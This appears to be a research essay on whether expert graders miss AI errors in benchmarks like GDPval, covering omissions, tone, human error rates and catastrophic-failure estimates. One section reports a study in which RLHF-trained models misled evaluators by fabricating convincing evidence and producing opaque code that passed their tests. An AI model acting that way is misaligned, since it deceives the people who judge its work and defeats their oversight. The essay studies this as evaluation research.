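Invented details can also be easy to spot, at least for someone who knows the case. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by an AI system. One draft listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invented details. This is only one error, and the doctors probably read more closely than a grader choosing between two documents would, because they were preparing the note for use.

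Conspicuous errors raise the share of an AI's errors that graders catch, but they are the easiest for developers to find and fix. If a new model no longer omits a required spreadsheet, its error rate falls, and a larger share of its remaining errors will be hard to see. Graders could therefore catch a smaller share of its errors even as its work improves.

### Errors that leave nothing to notice

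Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026), which tests AI agents on realistic tax assignments, describes an error that a reader could easily miss. A client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, usually only if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify.

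It did not tell her that she would stop qualifying for the tax break around the end of August 2027. She could lose it if the sale fell through and the next buyer took until that autumn. OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus included it in all five.

Every sentence of such an answer can be true, so a grader who checked both dates, the two-year rule and the $250,000 would find nothing wrong. To notice the error, the grader has to think of a question that neither Anna nor the agent asked. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the same point about omissions, which readers can catch only by recognising what is absent. AI reviewers also have this difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions.

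Graders can find other errors only by checking the source files. In another of Surge AI's assignments, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states. A tax memo that accepted the client's account would be internally consistent, so a grader would have to open the log to find the error.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records, and one of them found an error of this kind by going back to the record. An AI summary said a patient's diabetes medication was increased "due to worsening control". The statement looked right because the dose had gone up. But according to the full record, the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that would have shown worsening control had not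 yet been done.

Extra material can also hide an error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), based partly on evaluations by ten domain experts, describes wrong answers that included tangential background or speculation, which obscured the central mistake and made it harder to verify. An AI can produce this material very quickly, while a professional has to spend time writing it.

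People also leave things out, so none of this shows that hidden errors are unique to AI. The audit of hospital discharge notes found six omissions in the AI's 50 drafts. Six doctors had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. The study takes this as a sign that the missing details were not very important, though the doctors and the AI may also have shared a blind spot. In the primary care study, the raters sometimes preferred the AI's summary because it omitted less.

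A grader can notice an omission in one deliverable by comparing it with another. A grader who reads about the August 2027 deadline in the human adviser's letter will probably look for it in the AI's letter, unless the human's letter mentions it only briefly on page six and the grader takes it for a minor detail.

Surge AI found Astra's omission by a different method. Tax experts list criteria for each task in advance, and an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. Most of the failures may not involve a decisive error, so this pass rate isn't comparable to a GDPval win rate. But a grader with such a list already knows that the deadline matters, which a GDPval grader would have to think of unprompted.

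### How wording hides wrong answers

Hosking and colleagues also varied the tone of AI answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers under-reported factual errors overall, by more in assertive answers and by less in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

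This experiment is the clearest evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder to detect, but it has limits. The researchers made the reference judgments themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, and they acknowledge that these judgments are not strictly unbiased. The evaluators were crowdworkers, who agreed with each other less about factual errors than about any other kind. All the answers came from AI models, so the experiment compares assertive AI with cautious AI and does not estimate how assertive professionals are.

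*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often evaluators approved a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained to earn high ratings. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew which answers were right and counted approvals only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

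| Task | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, training based on judgments of correctness | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, training based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first row is equivalent to a fall in the detection rate from 59% to 35%. The models had hardly become more accurate. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Evaluators therefore checked the good-looking work at least as much, but their checking failed more often, whereas the argument from polish usually assumes that such work gets less checking.

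In the reading task, the later model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier one might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. More surprisingly, the programs became less readable. Evaluators could no longer follow the logic and had to rely on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs passed. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, greater complexity also made developers more likely to accept incorrect code. Evaluators can therefore miss errors both in work that looks elegant and in work that is too tangled to follow.

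Both experiments used models that are now very old, and most of their evaluators were not specialists working at their own pace. More recent evidence on tone is weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, the accuracy of the medical advice affected participants' trust the most, and they often recognised bad advice. Tone had little effect, but participants heard even the tentative version as confident, so the study may not have changed tone enough to test it.

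### A wrong grade with two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts' willingness to correct a mistake depends on its supposed source. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and told each teacher at random that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers were given a checklist showing which answers were correct, and then gave their own mark.

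When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of about 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had given it and about 1.6 if they believed an AI had. The difference was 0.3 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, or 22% of the error under the human label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the average errors were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the uncertainty is wide enough that an effect as large as the one for harsh marks can't be ruled out.

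The label mattered less than the teachers' reluctance to move away from the proposed mark. That mark was three points off, so an average error of 1.4 means that teachers left nearly half of the mistake uncorrected, even when it came from a colleague and a checklist gave them the answer. Some teachers may have disagreed about what the work deserved. An older study of doctors, *Do as AI say*, found the same reluctance but no difference between labels. Doctors often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

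Goulas and colleagues' main explanation for their result is that teachers let a harsh AI mark stand because they thought the AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more competent in both conditions. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and they describe this evidence as suggestive.

The result is only limited evidence about blind comparisons. GDPval's graders see no label, so this kind of deference could affect only those who guess the source. The teachers were also correcting a mark that someone else had given, whereas a GDPval grader looks for errors in the work itself. And because the exercise was identical under both labels, the experiment excludes the differences in style, tone and type of error between AI and human work that the argument from polish is about.

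### Lawyers choosing the better document

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used a method closer to GDPval's. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. They set the level by varying how much depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance the instructions asked for. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then compared the documents in pairs.

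The experienced lawyers picked the document from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. They preferred the document meant to be worse about a third of the time. The researchers kept the differences subtle by rejecting some methods that would have made the levels easier to tell apart, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 69 and 67 times out of 100 on neighbouring levels.

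Length seems to account for much of the lawyers' preference for the better document, because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better document, beyond chance, was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the lawyers would have chosen correctly only about 56% of the time without length to help them. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. Length may also be part of quality, since a memo that covers more exceptions has to be longer, and Yang and colleagues do not call the whole effect a bias.

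The same lawyers also scored documents against checklists that deducted points for invented or irrelevant material. Removing the deductions hardly changed how well their scores matched the intended levels. When GPT-5.4 applied the checklists, its deductions cancelled much of what the better documents had gained, and removing them made its scores match the intended levels considerably better. The longer documents may have contained more mistakes, which GPT-5.4 caught and the lawyers missed, or GPT-5.4 may have deducted points unfairly. The study has no independent record of errors to show which explanation is right.

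The lawyers spent a median of under two minutes per comparison, while GDPval's graders averaged more than an hour. With so little time, the lawyers could do little but rely on visible signs such as length, so GDPval's graders should do better. The experiment therefore shows that experts under time pressure are only moderately sensitive to quality. It included no human-written documents, so it can't show whether the lawyers would have been more sensitive to a colleague's mistakes.

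There is also evidence that comparisons reward correct answers quite reliably. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ranked 10 to 27 AI models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, once by accuracy and once by having an AI judge choose between pairs of answers without seeing the solution. On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. Correcting for style, including length and the number of headings and lists, changed the rankings very little.

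That result is more reassuring for leaderboards that compare AI models with each other than for win rates against people. If every model writes with similar polish, the advantage largely cancels out between them, but it remains when a model competes with an accountant who writes differently. Remeli and Hardt say that style can distort absolute measurements even where it barely affects rankings. Their study also used AI judges to mark questions with short, definite answers, which is very different from choosing between two tax memos.

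### GDPval's slides, spreadsheets and plain text

GDPval's results suggest that appearance affects graders' verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates by file format, without stating whether they include ties.

| Format | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | – |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint | 48% | – |
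| Other | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder suggests that neat layout and strong visuals win points for the AI even when the content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. But plain text may simply include more work that the models did badly. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text deliverables tend to involve different occupations and types of task from other formats. Plain text and PowerPoint together make up less than a fifth of the deliverables, so the rates for those two formats rest on few tasks.

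Comparing the two models avoids some of this problem, because they attempted the same tasks. GPT-5 leads Claude by eight points on plain text but trails it by nine on Excel files. A different mix of tasks could produce that reversal only if the models had different strengths, and Patwardhan and colleagues do describe GPT-5 as better at accuracy and Claude as better at aesthetics. Excel files have a layout to judge and plain text doesn't, so the reversal fits the idea that layout can outweigh accuracy, though with so few text tasks it is suggestive at most.

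This doesn't show that graders missed more errors in the spreadsheets, because good layout can raise a win rate in two ways. Graders may like the layout for its own sake, which raises q, or it may stop them from noticing errors, which lowers d_A. In the worked example, where 30% of AI deliverables are flawed, the formula puts the AI's win rate about 17 points higher when graders notice none of its errors than when they notice all of them. The gap between Claude's plain text and its PDFs is 32 points, so missed errors alone can't account for it unless decisive errors are much more common than in that example.

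The new prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points could likewise have made graders like the AI's presentation more or led them to miss more of its errors. In the worked example, a slightly stronger preference for the AI's presentation would produce that rise by moving q from 0.60 to about 0.67. Missed errors alone would produce it only if the share of AI errors that graders notice fell from 40% to about 11%. A change in preference is much more plausible, particularly since GPT-5 had been losing mainly because of its formatting.

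A rise in q still makes each missed AI error inflate the win rate more. In the example, about four of the five extra points would remain under full detection, and nearly one would be added inflation.

The prompt might also have made the work more accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues say it encouraged GPT-5 to check its deliverables rigorously for correctness and to inspect their layout, but the version they published is almost entirely about appearance. It required GPT-5 to turn each page into an image, look at the images, run automatic checks for cut-off or overlapping text, compare the deliverable with the instructions, and make sure it was submitting the right, uncorrupted files. The comparison with the instructions could catch a missing section, but none of the five steps requires redoing a calculation.

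The changes in behaviour were also mostly visual. The share of runs in which GPT-5 looked at its own deliverables as images rose from 15% to 97%, and egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%. But OpenAI also let the model fetch material from the web and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, and either change could have removed real errors. The paper credits the five-point gain to prompting in one place but presents the prompt and the other changes together in another, so we can't say with confidence how much each contributed.

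### How close the evidence comes to two detection rates

Measuring d_A and d_H directly would require AI and human deliverables for the same tasks, an independent record of the decisive errors in each deliverable, and expert graders who don't know whether a deliverable came from an AI or a human. Each of the main studies has some of these elements.

| Study | What evaluators judged | Independent record of errors | Evaluators |
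|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertive and cautious AI answers | Yes, by the researchers | Crowdworkers |
| Wen and colleagues | AI answers before and after training | Yes | Readers and students |
| Goulas and colleagues | One wrong mark with two labels | Yes | Teachers |
| Yang and colleagues | AI documents at three quality levels | No | Lawyers |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | AI and human deliverables | No | Professionals in 44 occupations |

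The available studies can't show whether graders miss AI errors more often than human errors, because those that record errors include no human work for comparison, and GDPval, which does include it, has no record of errors. Graders plausibly miss AI errors more often when the AI's work is well presented, but the evidence doesn't support a specific figure such as 40% or 80%. They could also miss AI errors less often than human errors if the model's mistakes are mostly crude.

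Raters in the primary care study noticed 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. Without a record of the errors they missed, these counts can't show whether the raters caught a similar share of the errors in each set.

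## How often the human professionals' work is wrong

Errors that graders overlook in the professionals' work lower the AI's win rate, so showing that the rate is inflated requires an error rate for the professionals as well as for the AI. Suppose graders notice no errors and 10% of the AI's deliverables contain a decisive one. If q, the rate at which graders prefer the AI's deliverable when they see no errors in either, is 0.60, the reported win rate would still be correct if about 14% of the human deliverables also contained a decisive error. If q is 0.85, the human error rate would have to be about 39%.

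### Accountants scored against known answers

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to build tests and training data for AI, gave 12 licensed accountants simplified tasks from one of its benchmarks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that the accountants scored about 37% on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on each of its 20 attempts.

The accountants averaged about five and a half years' experience. They worked on four scenarios set at month-end close, when a company's accountants reconcile its records and settle the month's figures. In each, they had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Mercor scored the tables against known answers, so errors counted even if a reader would have missed them.

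Human scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude finished every attempt in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI improves accountants' work, but the AI's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

The accountants scored 37% on average, but the share of their tables with a decisive error could be higher or lower than 63%, since nobody got everything right. A table could meet 90% of the criteria and still have the wrong closing balance, or meet only 70% and have just minor faults.

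The tasks were also unusually easy to get wrong. Mercor's experts had originally designed them to defeat AI models, and over time they added realistic requirements that were hard to spot. These requirements built on each other, so one overlooked number could ruin a whole table. For example, an accountant who recorded an invoice in the wrong month might get the month's expenses, the amount owed and the profit wrong, and lose marks for all three. The experts expected junior accountants to average only 30% and mid-level ones 55%, so the actual result did not surprise them.

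The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no previous experience with the company. Someone who closes the same books every month knows which files are unreliable and who can explain an odd payment. Barton acknowledges that these conditions made the tasks harder and that the study tested the skills AI is best at, such as searching files and following detailed instructions.

Claude's perfect record is less conclusive than it looks. An AI that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 20 perfect attempts in a row, and Claude's 20 attempts covered only four scenarios. The full tasks are much harder. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model met 56.4% of the criteria on average and that no model succeeded on any attempt at 58% of the tasks. The top score on the benchmark's leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*,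 is 71.5%.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject. Barton concludes that the most advanced benchmarks should move towards tasks that people could not previously do or afford, and notes that some tasks already take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor sells this kind of work. It also designed the tasks, hired the accountants and published the results itself, though its commercial interest doesn't make the scores wrong.

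Even with these limits, the study identifies a kind of human error that a blind comparison could easily miss. The accountants overlooked requirements buried in the files, and a grader with similar training might overlook them too. Suppose 60% of the human tables and 5% of the AI's contain a decisive error, graders notice 40% of the errors on each side, and q is 0.60. The AI's measured win rate would then be 68.5%, compared with 81.6% if graders noticed every error. A blind comparison would therefore probably understate the AI's performance on work like this.

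### Law professors flagging harmful answers

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, ran a blind comparison of answers by law professors and AI, in which graders could also report serious faults in any answer. They recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by the others. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, at a length based on the professors' sample answers. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

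The professors made 2,918 comparisons, each time choosing which of two anonymous answers they would rather give a student, with no option to call a tie. Some pairs contained two AI answers. When one answer came from a professor and the other from an AI, the judges chose the AI's 75.33% of the time on average, and the lowest rate among the 16 judges was 56%.

Judges could also flag either or both answers as poor enough to harm a student's learning. On average, 3.53% of the judges who saw an AI answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. With only 16 professors, their average is uncertain, but its 95% interval (9.0% to 15.1%) is well above the AI's (2.4% to 4.6%).

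The professors' individual rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%. The highest rate alone does not explain the gap, because removing that professor lowers the human average only to about 10% if every professor counts equally.

Salinas and colleagues tested whether writing style could explain the AI's wins. They measured seven features of each answer, including its length, readability, structure, confidence and use of legal references, and built a statistical model to predict the winner from them alone. Longer answers won more often, while answers that were easier to read or used teaching devices, such as questions to the student, won less often. The AI consistently won more often than the model predicted, and the difference was largest where its predicted chance of winning was lowest.

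The researchers infer that the AI's content was at least part of its appeal. This is reasonable, but the style features they used come from words and sentence patterns, so they could miss other appealing aspects of style, such as an argument that flows smoothly. Professors can also find content appealing when it is wrong. The test covered only which answer the professors preferred, so it doesn't explain why they flagged fewer of the AI's answers.

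The professors who judged the answers could flag only the harm they noticed. If the judges were equally good at recognising harm on both sides and raised no false alarms, the professors' answers were harmful about 3.4 times as often as the AI's. But the two sides could have been equally harmful. If 15% of the answers on each side were harmful, judges who recognised 80% of the harmful human answers and 23% of the harmful AI answers would have produced almost the same flag rates as those observed.

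That would be a very large difference in detection. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the biggest drop in detection after a model's training was from 53% to 30%. If the professors had detected 53% of the harmful human answers and 30% of the harmful AI ones, about 23% of the human answers and 12% of the AI answers would have been harmful, so the AI would still have done better. Those experiments involved different evaluators and compared AI with AI, so the difference here could be larger. But they suggest that lower detection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and that the AI probably did give fewer harmful answers.

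Salinas and colleagues found no significant difference in the AI's win rate between questions with a clear answer, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer, and more open ones. Errors should be easier to spot when a question has a clear answer, so if hidden errors were responsible for much of the AI's success, it should have won less often on those questions.

They also checked whether the best professors, judged by how often their own answers won, were more likely to notice flaws in the AI's answers. These professors showed no clear tendency to prefer their colleagues' work to the AI's, though a modest tendency would be hard to detect with only 16 professors. Neither result rules out errors that every professor missed. Finding those would take an independent check of the answers.

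"Harmful" is also a broad label here. A muddled explanation could hinder a student's learning without containing a legal error, so the professors' 12% is not an error rate in the sense used for e_H. The label is much milder than GDPval's catastrophic failure category, which covers work that would be dangerous to use.

### Mistakes in experts' reference solutions

Experts can be wrong even when they write the answers used to score an AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations and their solutions, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

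The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' original solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

These specialists had good reason to be careful, and many had adapted the problems from their own recent papers. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were wrong, but even three would be 6% of the set. The true number could be higher, because an error made by both the specialist and Astra would not have shown up as a disagreement. Some specialists used AI tools while solving the problems, so some of the errors may have come from those tools.

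In a larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in six physics benchmarks. They had physicists check both the questions and the reference solutions. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter, they repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same automated evaluator.

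Many repairs added a missing assumption or clarified a convention, and an ambiguous question can have a correct solution, so the 58% figure is not the share of answers that experts got wrong. In some of the other benchmarks, much of the problem was automated graders rejecting correct answers written in a different form. The audit is stronger evidence for checking apparent AI errors than for any estimate of how often experts miscalculate.

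GDPval's graders have no answer key, and they compare the human deliverable with the AI's instead of treating the human's as correct. They can still make the same kind of mistake. If the human and AI forecasts give different cash balances for March, a grader has to work out which is right, and may trust the one that uses the more familiar method. In the physics study, the researchers could ask the person who wrote the solution. Patwardhan and colleagues describe no such step for GDPval's comparisons.

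GDPval's automated grader is closer to the physics case. It uses a rubric that one expert writes and another reviews. If both experts overlook the same mistake, the grader may penalise an AI deliverable for getting that point right.

### GDPval's professionals

The people in these studies worked under very different conditions from GDPval's professionals.

| | Accountants | Law professors | GDPval's professionals |
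|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 5.5 years on average | Median of 16 years since tenure | 14 years on average |
| Time per piece of work | Mostly 30 minutes to 3 hours | About 3 minutes | About 7 hours on average |
| Source of the task | An unfamiliar company's files | Colleagues' questions | Their own careers |
| Reviews before scoring | None described | None described | At least 3, average of 5 |

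The professors' error rate is the hardest to apply to GDPval. Salinas and colleagues told the professors to answer as if a student had asked in person, and to avoid research if they could. A professor who misremembers a case under those conditions might well get it right in a written memo. The AI systems lost little from having to answer briefly.

GDPval's professionals probably made far fewer decisive errors than Mercor's accountants. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, who had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, then complete a practice task. The professionals also wrote their own tasks, so they knew which files mattered and what the finished work should contain, and were unlikely to be misled by a document they had made confusing on purpose, such as a lease.

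The reviews provide less assurance about accuracy than their number suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues describe three main stages. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was representative and that another professional could complete it with the material provided. A third expert then worked with the writer until the task met OpenAI's quality standards. Any of these reviewers could have noticed an error such as rent counted twice, but no stage explicitly required them to redo the calculations. A seven-hour project also has more places where an error could go unnoticed than a three-minute answer.

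GPT-5's results hint that GDPval's professionals made fewer errors than Mercor's accountants. GPT-5 scored about 69% on Mercor's simplified tasks, nearly twice the accountants' average, but won only 39.0% of its GDPval comparisons. The two figures measure different things, and GPT-5 lost many GDPval comparisons because of its formatting, which would matter much less in a table scored against known answers. Still, if GDPval's professionals had made errors as often as Mercor's accountants, and graders had noticed most of those errors, GPT-5 should have won more often.

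None of this provides an error rate for GDPval's human deliverables. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, reuses them as useful reference points but does not assume they are error-free.

Patwardhan and colleagues published severity ratings, from acceptable to catastrophic, for GPT-5's losing deliverables but not for the human ones. Without a human rate of catastrophic failure for comparison, readers can't tell whether the AI is more or less dangerous than the professionals.

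The same omission affects OpenAI's estimates of how much time and money AI could save. These assume that a professional reviews the AI's deliverable and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't allow for the possibility that the human deliverable is "also undesirable", or for the time someone would spend reviewing it. If a manager would also have had to send back the professional's forecast, the estimates understate the benefit of using AI.

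In a fairer exercise, experts would rate all 220 public human deliverables, mixed with AI ones, without knowing the source of each. The human deliverables that won need rating too, because they could also be seriously flawed. OpenAI estimates that reviewing a deliverable takes an expert 109 minutes and costs $86 on average. At that rate, rating every human deliverable once would take about 400 hours and cost about $19,000. OpenAI would need to do this only once for the current tasks, since each new model is compared with the same human work. The ratings would still miss any errors the experts didn't notice, but so do the ratings of GPT-5.

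## What shares of catastrophic AI failure have been reported

OpenAI has published one study of how serious GPT-5's failures in GDPval were. The study covered only deliverables that had lost to a human's, and experts rated about 3% of those catastrophic.

### GDPval's severity study

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the relevant occupations to sort each of GPT-5's losing deliverables into one of four categories.

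| Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud, an insult to a customer or instructions that would injure someone | about 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use but not offensive or dangerous, such as an incoherent or irrelevant answer | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but weaker than the human's, for example because it lacked helpful detail | about 48% |
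| N/A | The new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought the AI's deliverable was better | about 23% |

The paper gives the 3% and 23% figures and a combined 29% for bad or catastrophic failures. The other two figures come from subtraction, and all of them are approximate.

The later conference version repeats these results and adds no other model. A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues updates the win rates and puts the top model at roughly 74% counting ties, but it has no new severity ratings. The only published severity ratings therefore describe a model from August 2025.

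Some serious errors don't clearly fit any of the categories. A forecast that counts the rent twice could lead an owner to close a profitable shop, but it isn't incoherent and wouldn't injure anyone. One expert might call it dangerously wrong and another merely bad. The catastrophic category is also very broad, since it includes both insulting a customer and causing physical injury.

The fourth category records a preference, not severity. A nurse who believed that both care plans would harm the patient, but that the AI's would do less harm, would probably choose N/A, and the danger would go unrecorded.

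The experts may also have known that the deliverable came from an AI and that a colleague had already rejected it. They would have known this if they saw the wording of the published definitions, which refer to "the model completion" and, in the fourth, mention disagreeing with the original grader. They might then have searched harder for faults or judged them more harshly.

### From losses to all of GPT-5's work

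GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons, so it failed to win 61%. If 3% of those were catastrophic, the share of all its deliverables is

0.61 × 3% ≈ 1.8%

or about 18 in every 1,000. The same calculation puts bad or catastrophic deliverables at about 18% of the total. Experts found another 29% usable but weaker than the human's, and in the remaining 14% they thought GPT-5 should have won.

Even 1.8% may be slightly too high, because the 39.0% counts only wins. The remaining 61% includes ties as well as losses, while the severity study covered losses. If a tenth of all comparisons had been ties, GPT-5 would have lost 51%, and catastrophic losses would be 1.5% of the total.

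In the conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues report on the same page as the severity ratings that graders' comments mentioned factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's samples. That figure is a share of all samples, while the 3% for catastrophic failures is a share of losses. Catastrophic failures made up 1.8% of all samples, so they were less common than mentioned factual errors, but a reader who overlooks the different denominators could conclude the opposite.

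The same table also reports how often models left out a requested deliverable, and here it includes other companies' models. The rate was 1.4% of samples for GPT-5, 1.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, 6.0% for Grok 4 and 7.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these failures are probably not catastrophic, since a client who receives no spreadsheet at least knows that something is wrong.

An average over 44 occupations can also hide a high rate in a few of them. Bad directions from a concierge are unlikely to hurt anyone, but a bad care plan could. If a catastrophic error were possible in only a quarter of the tasks, GPT-5's overall rate of 1.8% would mean a rate of about 7% on those tasks. If experts rated each of GPT-5's roughly 1,200 losses once, only about 36 ratings would be catastrophic, which is too few to estimate a rate for each occupation.

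### Severe errors in deliverables that won

Nobody rated the severity of errors in the deliverables with which GPT-5 won. The full share of catastrophic deliverables is

(share lost × catastrophic share of losses) + (share won × catastrophic share of wins)

and the study estimates only the first half. The 1.8% therefore assumes that none of the wins was catastrophic. Other assumptions give higher totals:

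| Catastrophic share of GPT-5's wins | Catastrophic share of all its work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.8% |

The 3% catastrophic rate applies to GPT-5's losses, though it is commonly misread as applying to all its work. The two rates would match only if its wins were catastrophic as often as its losses. Its wins were probably catastrophic less often, because a grader who notices a dangerous error will usually prefer the other deliverable. But errors that graders miss tend to end up in the wins.

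In the earlier worked example with a 59.6% win rate, about 42% of the AI's losing deliverables and 22% of its winning ones contain a decisive error. Someone who checked every loss perfectly, but none of the wins, would find only 56% of the flawed deliverables. Catastrophic errors may be easier to notice than ordinary decisive ones, in which case a smaller share would end up among the wins.

The experts could also have missed severe errors in the losing deliverables. If a report lost because it had black squares on every page, for example, the expert who rated it might not have checked its figures for dangerous errors.

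Mistakes in the ratings could also make the 1.8% figure too high, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum. If experts wrongly labeled 1% of the non-catastrophic losing deliverables as catastrophic, the true rate of catastrophic failure would be about 2% of losses and about 1.2% of all deliverables.

### What happens to the figure when a model wins more

GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, and OpenAI has published no severity ratings for it. As an illustration, suppose a model with that loss rate had the same mix of severities among its losses as GPT-5. A study like OpenAI's would then find catastrophic errors in 3% of the model's losses, or about 0.45% of all its work, which is a quarter of GPT-5's figure.

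Such a fall could greatly exaggerate the improvement. Suppose graders missed catastrophic errors in another 1.2% of each model's deliverables, all of which they rated as wins or ties.

| | GPT-5 | Hypothetical model that loses 15.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic errors found among losses | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| Catastrophic errors missed (assumed) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Total | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Share of the total that the study finds | 60% | 27% |

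The published figure would fall by 75%, but the real one by only 45%. The study would reflect the model's dangerous errors less accurately, because a larger share of them would be in work that nobody rated.

A model's catastrophic failure rate could fall without the model making fewer severe errors. OpenAI's formatting prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points. If the severity mix among the remaining losses stayed the same, the catastrophic share of all work would fall from about 1.8% to 1.7% because some losses had become wins.

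This illustration's weak point is its assumption that the mix of losses stays the same. A better model might lose mostly on matters of taste, with far fewer than 3% of its losses catastrophic. Or it might make fewer formatting errors, so that its remaining losses were more serious. A model that loses 15.1% of the time would match GPT-5's 1.8% rate of catastrophic failure if about 12% of its losses were catastrophic. New ratings could show which possibility is closer to the truth for GPT-5.5.

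### Severe harm in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI systems' medical recommendations could seriously harm a patient. It avoids the problem of unrated wins by checking every answer against a list of possible errors. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology, and come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The researchers altered details to hide the patients' identities.

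Each case had a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A 9 meant leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant taking it could. Across all cases, the physicians made 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so.

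Physicians decided what was dangerous, and an AI grader only matched each system's advice to the list. On a sample of 1,410 labels, the grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

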